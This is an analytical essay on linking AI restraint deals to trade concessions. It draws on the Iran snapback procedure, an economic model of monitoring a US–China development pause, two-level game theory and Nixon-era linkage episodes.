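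UN sanctions normally need a vote that any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto. The Iran deal's negotiators reversed this with a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep the relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

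The United States was the first to stop keeping its side of the nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. European governments wanted trade to continue, but most large companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks. Snapback could restore sanctions on Iran but not trade with it, so it gave Iran no remedy.

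Iran could resume its programme, and after waiting a year it began to exceed the limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. It couldn't get back the uranium it had shipped abroad, but it could make more. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, nearly every other member of the Council answered that the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal.

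Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran restricted inspections. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback over Iranian violations. Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* notes that the three countries offered to use the 30 days before UN sanctions returned to discuss an extension. Mishra (2025) reports that a resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed a week later by 4 votes to 9, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025).

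The sanctions returned on 28 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains that they restored a ban on Iranian enrichment as well as economic penalties. The procedure worked as its designers intended, because Iran's friends couldn't block it.

Russia and China could refuse to help carry out the sanctions, though. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) describes how the two countries resisted reviving the body that oversees the sanctions. The United States then sought a new monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). In November the G7 countries said they would keep applying the sanctions (Sputnik, *G7 Countries Call on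 Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, 2026). Iran insists that the UN resolution behind them expired in October 2025, and said so again in a letter of 2 December 2026 (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*). Trade can still get around automatic sanctions if large trading partners deny that the sanctions exist, which is another form of backfilling.

Sanctions restored by snapback are also hard to lift. The United States and Iran fought for more than three months in 2026 before they signed a memorandum on 14 June that opened 60 days of talks. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) points out that the relief Iran wanted depended partly on the divided Security Council. Permanent members could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but they could veto lifting them. A deal with an automatic penalty therefore needs an agreed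 way for a state to earn relief after returning to compliance.

Iran is no longer willing to act first. In November a senior Iranian security official rejected "paper commitments" and demanded practical American steps before new diplomacy, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran demands practical US steps before diplomacy, senior security official says* (2026). JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran also ruled out inspections while the United States threatened to attack it. By the IAEA's account, Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Beijing can see from this history that an American president may abandon a deal while the other side is complying, a risk that also depends on domestic politics.

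### Whether linked treaties hold better

Three famous failures can't show how often linked agreements fail, or whether the same agreements would have lasted longer without linkage. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, compared alliances that included trade provisions with alliances that didn't. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. These states are prone to invasion, so their allies have a strong reason to abandon them. Poast argued that if trade provisions kept allies loyal to buffer states, they should help almost anywhere.

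Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies and fewer attacks by third parties, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often. In *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast reports that trade provisions made alliance commitments more credible between 1860 and 1945. Offers of trade didn't help states reach alliances between 1815 and 1859, so the benefits of linkage may depend on the period.

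The comparison doesn't prove that the trade provisions caused the better compliance. An ally that already cared more about a buffer state may have been more willing to sign a trade agreement with it. Trade could also have given the ally a direct interest in the buffer state's survival, apart from any fear of losing trade as punishment. And while an ally's failure to send troops is public, a state that broke an AI deal would try to hide it, so trade provisions would deter it only if inspectors had a good chance of detecting the violation.

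### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Detection speed matters even more in an AI deal because the time available may shrink. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models and continue safety research, but keep adding chips.

If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. That is twice its original lag, because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to absorb as the gap closes. The leader can use this 12-month response window to discover the cheating and restart.

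Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme launched later in the pause has more chips and covers the same gap faster. The window falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's visible capabilities have changed.

A shorter window requires closer monitoring. In Gan's example each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that is caught gets 1.0 because the other restarts. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of catching it in time is at least

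(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

Inspectors make discoveries at random times, so they must make them more often to have the same 32 percent chance of a discovery in less time. That requires more expensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of the monitoring needed | Each country's gain from cooperating |
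|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so it lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the remaining pause is too short for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile.

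These dates illustrate how the model works and don't predict how long a treaty would last. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and chooses the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The 18.9-month figure also assumes the leader can restart immediately after a discovery. A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9.

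The results depend heavily on how far apart the two countries are. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement even at the start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. This complicates Plan A, which would publish algorithms and let China approach the American frontier. Gan finds that a pause between equals can work only if a secret programme needs a long lead to become decisive. With a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

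Gan's model also depends on a credible threat to restart. In the underlying scenario, where the risk of catastrophe is much higher, a leader that caught a cheater early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that might kill everyone. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Withdrawing trade could help during those first six months, because a frightened government would be more willing to raise tariffs than to resume a dangerous race.

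Even where deterrence works, a large risk remains. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A security official would probably want much better monitoring than the minimum needed to make cheating unprofitable on average.

### Whether a side concession could buy more time

Gan's model has no side concession, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader makes a concession that raises the follower's payoff by 0.25 and lowers the leader's by 0.2, the same ratio as in the market-opening example. The follower now gets 2.75 from cooperating. If it loses the whole concession by cheating, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it.

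The leader's gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.3, so it will pay less for monitoring. Even so, the shortest workable window drops from 6.89 months to about 4.75, and cooperation lasts until about month 29 instead of month 18.9.

That result assumes that a successful cheater loses the concession. If the follower can cheat secretly and still collect all of it, its payoff from undetected cheating rises from 3.2 to 3.45, and the agreement ends at about month 18.5, slightly earlier than with no concession. A real concession would fall between these cases. It would work better if most of its value came after a secret programme would have become obvious, and if the giver could still withdraw it then.

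The leader may also become the one that wants to cheat. Gan's main example assumes a fixed 12-month window for responding to cheating by the leader, but the leader's chips would multiply too. If that window shrinks in the way Gan considers for equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4 without the concession but only until about month 2 with it, because the leader gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. An exchange that reassures the follower could therefore alarm it again unless inspectors watch the leader more closely.

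A concession that benefits both countries avoids this problem. Joint safety research raises the value of cooperation for both the leader and the follower, and cheaper monitoring equipment lets both afford longer protection. Offering chips as a concession would do the opposite. In Gan's model, if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

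The two governments could also limit the growth of computing power, since the window shrinks only because they keep adding chips during the pause. Plan A's joint control of the chip supply would let them do this. Their chipmakers would lose sales, and a side concession might be better used to compensate for that loss than offered in return for the pause alone.

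## What linkage costs at home and in other disputes

The market-opening example treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a president who agrees to open the market still has to persuade people at home to bear the cost. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators look for terms they can both accept, and at the second, each takes the result home to the people who must approve it. Putnam calls this approval "ratification", whether it comes from a parliamentary vote or from generals who could otherwise wreck the deal. The terms a country would ratify are its "win-set", and the two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

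A small win-set can help a negotiator. Suppose A's legislature would never open more than 70 percent of the market. A then opens 70 percent in return for B's restraint instead of 95 percent, and gains 3.2 instead of 2.2. But if the legislature would open only 30 percent, there is no deal, because B needs at least 40 percent. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, American officials kept reminding Panama that 67 senators had to approve the treaty.

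A government may also sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The other side may not be able to tell this from deliberate cheating, and will ask for a larger concession in advance if it expects defection.

### Who gains and who pays

A package can win over people who would have opposed either half. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other governments were asking for but couldn't win the argument at home. The summit helped these minorities prevail, and the governments kept nearly all their promises.

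An AI deal could have a similar effect in the United States, where some people in the industry already want to slow down. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September 2026 for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. A Chinese commitment would answer the objection that slowing down hands the lead to China.

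Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested whether package deals overcome domestic opposition, using American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Japanese and European farmers fought hard against imports, but their governments were more likely to open farm markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. Manufacturers who wanted to export more then had a reason to lobby for farm concessions.

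The issues have to be tied together firmly. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, which covers 267 cases, distinguishes talks that merely put several issues on the agenda from talks that end in one agreement to accept or reject as a whole. If manufacturers can get a separate agreement, they needn't spend any effort on rice or beef. In the trade talks of the 1970s, governments treated agriculture as a side issue. Schoppa points out in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's later book, that industrial tariffs fell a great deal but Europe and Japan kept most of their farm protection.

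For AI, this mechanism would probably work better in China than in the United States. Access to the American market would give Chinese exporters a reason to favour restraint. American manufacturers that compete with Chinese imports would lose sales, and would get only the same protection from dangerous AI as everyone else. Many AI companies would oppose a cap anyway, so the package could unite two groups against it that otherwise have little in common.

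Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 senators would support an AI restraint deal on its own. If adding a tariff cut loses 15 of them and wins over 5 others, support falls to 50. Washington could also ask Beijing to buy more farm goods, which might bring back some senators from farm states, but Beijing would want something in return.

### Paying the losers

Governments commonly compensate the people who lose from a deal, a practice the political scientist Frederick Mayer examined in *Managing Domestic Differences in International Negotiations* (1992). President Carter's staff offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Davis notes that Japan passed a $6 billion package for rural areas when it ratified the farm agreement from the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994.

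In the market-opening example, A's manufacturers might bear the opening's entire cost of 3.8. The government could in principle compensate them in full and still leave the country 2.2 better off. But the gain is avoided danger, which brings in no revenue, so the government would have to raise the money from taxpayers, many of whom may doubt that the danger exists.

Governments can also present a deal as a matter of national security instead of compensating its opponents. Friman (1993), in *Side-payments versus security cards*, suggests the choice depends on how strongly people object to compensation and how serious an outside threat the country faces. American officials promoted the Bretton Woods monetary agreement of 1944 partly as a safeguard for peace. That approach is awkward for an AI deal with China, because many American politicians regard China itself as the threat. A president would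 have to convince them that uncontrolled AI is dangerous enough to justify concessions to China.

### Who could block a package in Washington and Beijing

Different concessions would provoke different opponents, but these groups could block or seriously weaken most packages.

| Group | Likely objection | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Harm to local industries, distrust of China | Reject a treaty, refuse money, or legislate new tariffs or export controls |
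| US AI companies | Less freedom to train models | Lobby, or challenge the limits in court |
| US chip firms | Lower sales if the deal limits computing power | Lobby, though they would welcome permission to sell to China |
| US security agencies | Exposure of secrets, help for China's military | Oppose export licences or inspectors' access |
| Chinese security agencies and military | Exposure of secrets, loss of a possible advantage | Delay inspections or restrict what inspectors see |
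| Chinese chipmakers and industrial planners | Competition from imported chips | Press Beijing to keep buyers away from foreign chips |

An American president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by signing an executive agreement or a political commitment. President Obama did this with the Iran deal, so his successor could leave it without asking Congress. Legislation would be harder to undo, but it would let Congress add its own conditions.

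Xi can probably overrule any single agency, but agencies can carry out his decisions slowly. Some Chinese officials and advisers also doubt that arms control serves a rising power. Beall writes in Townhall that when he mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Putnam advises judging a concession by how much it improves the chance of ratification, which may have little to do with its value to the country as a whole. If China's security agencies are the main obstacle, a tariff cut that pleases exporters may achieve nothing, while an inspection method that reveals less could be decisive. But outsiders are bad at identifying such obstacles. Even the allies who met at Bonn usually misread one another's domestic politics, and Chinese decision-making is much harder to observe.

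### Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet Union

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage their general policy towards the Soviet Union. In a letter of February 1969, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Nixon told senior officials that the great issues were "fundamentally interrelated". Moscow wanted to begin talks on limiting nuclear missiles, but Nixon delayed them, hoping to get Soviet help over Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin. After Nixon met the Soviet ambassador that month, an American diplomat judged that the Soviets were interested in negotiating but uneasy about the linkage, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

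Moscow did little to help on Vietnam, but the arms talks still opened that November. In 1971 it agreed to secure Western access to West Berlin, partly because West Germany had made this a condition for ratifying a treaty that accepted Europe's post-war borders. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a massive offensive with Soviet weapons. Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that the United States resumed bombing and mined North Vietnam's harbours three weeks before a planned summit in Moscow. The Soviet leaders held the summit anyway and signed two agreements limiting nuclear weapons. If they had linked arms control to Vietnam as Nixon did, both countries might have lost those agreements.

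Nixon also used trade. In October 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to repay $722 million of wartime debts, and Nixon promised to seek "most favoured nation" status for it, which would subject Soviet goods to the same ordinary tariffs as most countries' goods. Only Congress could grant that status, and Moscow would not owe most of the money until Congress did so.

Congress then added its own demand. In August 1972 Moscow had imposed a tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews trying to leave. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their proposal made a deal about trade and foreign policy also depend on how the Soviet government treated its own citizens.

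At first Moscow made concessions, offering exemptions from the tax and then setting it aside, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Jewish emigration rose from about 400 in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973, though Kissinger attributed much of the rise to quiet diplomacy. Kissinger now had to bargain with Jackson as well as Moscow, and he and Jackson reached an informal agreement in October 1974, according to State Department historians. Moscow would allow more people to leave, and Congress would let the president waive the restrictions for an 18-month trial period. Jackson publicly named 60,000 emigrants a year as his benchmark.

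The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger on 26 October denying that Moscow had given any such assurance. Kissinger didn't mention the letter when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December. Moscow published it on 18 December, and Congress passed the trade bill two days later. Congress also limited new government-backed loans to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years.

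On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. Vanik denied that emigration was the cause, and Jackson blamed Soviet disappointment over the limits on U.S. loans, according to JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*. Both men were defending their own law, but the loan limit probably mattered, because Moscow would have had to accept a humiliating public condition for much less than it had expected. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975. It passed 50,000 in 1979 with the law still in force, so Soviet leaders were evidently responding to more than the trade rules.

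The collapse of the trade agreement left the United States with less to withdraw when the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola's civil war later in 1975. It could still have stopped grain sales, but in January 1976 President Ford told American farmers that he wouldn't. A concession can gain so much support at home that the government can no longer withdraw it.

An AI package could fail in the same way if it needed legislation. Congress might agree to cut tariffs only if China also released prisoners or changed its policy in Xinjiang or Hong Kong. Many Americans would consider those demands more important than AI. But each would require Beijing to concede more, and Beijing would probably regard them as interference, as Moscow did.

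### Okinawa for textiles

Nixon used linkage more successfully with Japan, although it took him nearly three years. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) reconstructs the case from White House tapes and telephone transcripts. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had promised voters that he would recover Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Nixon had promised Southern textile makers, who had helped him win the 1968 election, that he would limit imports. Around May 1969, Nixon decided to make Sato restrict textile exports in return for the island.

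Kissinger and a Japanese envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, planned the bargain by telephone under the names "Dr. Jones" and "Mr. Yoshida". When Nixon and Sato met in November 1969, they agreed on Okinawa's return and, secretly, on terms for American nuclear weapons there and a promise by Sato to limit textile exports. Sato couldn't get the limits accepted at home, though he repeatedly told the White House he meant to keep his word. Putnam gives this as an example of involuntary defection. The secrecy can't have helped, since Sato was asking Japanese manufacturers to make a sacrifice without being able to tell the public what Japan was getting for it.

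Nixon kept the two issues linked. His aides warned that Southern senators could block the Okinawa treaty, and in August 1971 he imposed a surcharge on imports. He then gave Japan until 15 October to settle. Japan signed that day, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November.

Textile makers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also threatened the American industry. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American troops unless those exporters gave in. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they were secretly preparing to open relations with Beijing. Using Taiwan's defence as a bargaining tool over textiles could have upset what Nixon called a "much bigger game". They even ruled out offering Taiwan two or three submarines, and kept the talks with all three exporters to economic matters.

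Musgrave concludes that a president's control over linkage matters most when he wants to keep issues separate. This explains the Taiwan case well but the Hong Kong case less well, because Hong Kong was a British colony and Washington had no comparable security favour to withhold there.

The Japanese case also shows that linkage may serve a president's electoral interests. Nixon admitted privately that textile limits made no economic sense, but he used a major security concession to meet an electoral obligation. A president with valuable concessions to offer Beijing may prefer to trade them for soybean purchases before an election rather than for AI restraint, whose benefits would be less visible and might come after he had left office.

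### Spillover between disputes

Linkage can also let a quarrel over one issue end cooperation on another. In 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to slow talks on a second nuclear arms treaty, SALT II, because the Soviet Union was intervening in a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed linking the two. Carter signed the treaty in June 1979 but asked the Senate to put it aside after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never approved it. Both countries still broadly observed its limits until 1986, because each preferred them to an unrestricted build-up.

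Suppose an AI deal has a 10 percent chance of breaking down each year and a trade truce has a 20 percent chance. If the two are separate, the AI deal has about a 73 percent chance of lasting three years. If they are linked so that either breakdown ends both, and the risks are unrelated, that chance falls to about 37 percent. Linkage may make each breach less likely, but in this example it would have to cut the combined yearly risk from 28 percent to below 10 percent to make the AI deal safer.

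One remedy is a one-way link. China would lose its tariff cuts if it broke the AI limits, but a dispute over steel or Taiwan wouldn't release either side from those limits. China would then want protection against an American president who withdrew the tariff cuts for an unrelated reason. The deal could require Washington to offer a replacement of similar value within a few months, and allow China to resume development only if Washington failed to do so.

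### Paying for a build-up

A state that is rewarded for stopping something has a reason to do more of it first. In carbon markets, some chemical plants could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste product and powerful greenhouse gas, and the credits were worth far more than destroying the gas cost. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants increased their output of such waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more.

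China already has strong reasons to build AI, so the prospect of payment would probably change its plans only a little. The danger is greater with countries that have small AI programmes. If India or a Gulf state saw China receive tariff cuts for limiting its training runs, it might build data centers partly to have something to give up. North Korea received fuel oil and a promise of new power stations for agreeing to freeze its reactors, which set a poor example for other governments.

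Washington and Beijing could reduce this incentive by basing payments on the computing power a country had before talks began, and by paying for continued compliance rather than for each chip given up. Countries that never built large data centers should also get something, or they would have reason to regret their restraint. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided part of the problem by paying only the extra cost of complying.

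### When an ally's interests are for sale

In May 2026, on his way home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he had discussed with Xi a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. In a Fox News interview he called the package "a very good negotiating chip". His administration had earlier pressed Taiwan to spend more on its own defence. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States hadn't agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales.

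In *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, Drezner (2026) sees this as typical of Trump, who has long been willing to give way on human rights or security to get China to buy American goods. Drezner accepts that linking unrelated issues can make sense for a country with leverage in many fields. But he criticises using linkage without limit, and notes that most American governments since 1945 preferred to handle issues separately, each under its own rules. He thinks handling them separately is right where the rules seem to work.

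Those rules are valuable because allies plan around them. If Taiwan can't rely on weapons it was pressed to buy, Japan and South Korea may wonder which of their own interests are negotiable. The United States needs those governments to enforce chip controls, and would need them to stop other countries from building what an AI deal forbids. Even if Beijing accepted a cap in return for fewer arms sales, Washington might have weakened the coalition needed to enforce the cap. Trump was apparently risking allies' trust for purchases of aircraft and farm goods, which matter much less than AI restraint.

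### Whether to keep AI safety talks separate

All these drawbacks are reasons to keep talks about AI safety separate from trade and chips. Thorbecke argues that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She would judge the talks by whether each government learned what the other feared and was doing about it, so that suspicion didn't become an excuse for recklessness. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the dangers of advanced AI was about 60 percent higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, so she thinks the harder task is to convince Beijing that safety isn't another name for holding China back.

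Several other writers want similarly modest talks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" and expects each country to act on safety out of self-interest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating, and would keep export controls off the agenda. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) says Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024.

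The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and opposes any binding limit, however the two sides negotiate it. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours crisis channels and voluntary norms. It fears that talks will drift towards limits that only one side keeps, and gives two examples. Japan left the interwar naval treaties and built freely against rivals that had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

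The second example is more worrying, but that convention had no inspections, so it mainly shows the danger of limits that nobody can check. The institute says AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. But chips and large data centers come fairly close, at least while dangerous systems need a lot of them.

The naval example is weaker. The limits lasted more than a decade, Japan gave two years' notice before leaving, and the United States had for years built fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The 1922 treaty was also a package in which Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or America in return for their promise not to build new fortifications at Pacific bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Japan would probably have refused the limit without that concession.

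The main reply to Thorbecke is that separate talks give China little reason to make significant concessions. The 2024 meeting in Geneva seems to support this, but it may have failed for other reasons. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials. Better-matched delegations might have achieved more without linkage.

Thorbecke's own description of Beijing's fears also makes complete separation hard to imagine. If Chinese officials suspect that safety is a cover for containment, they will judge the talks partly by what Washington does about chips, even if chips are not on the agenda. They would be unlikely to accept a cap on training while new American controls reduced the computing power they could use within the cap.

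Separate talks are therefore better for measures that require little of either side, such as reporting accidents or comparing safety tests. Linking those to tariffs would put them at risk for no benefit. But China may refuse a cap without a side concession, and Washington would then have to accept some of the risks of linkage to get one.
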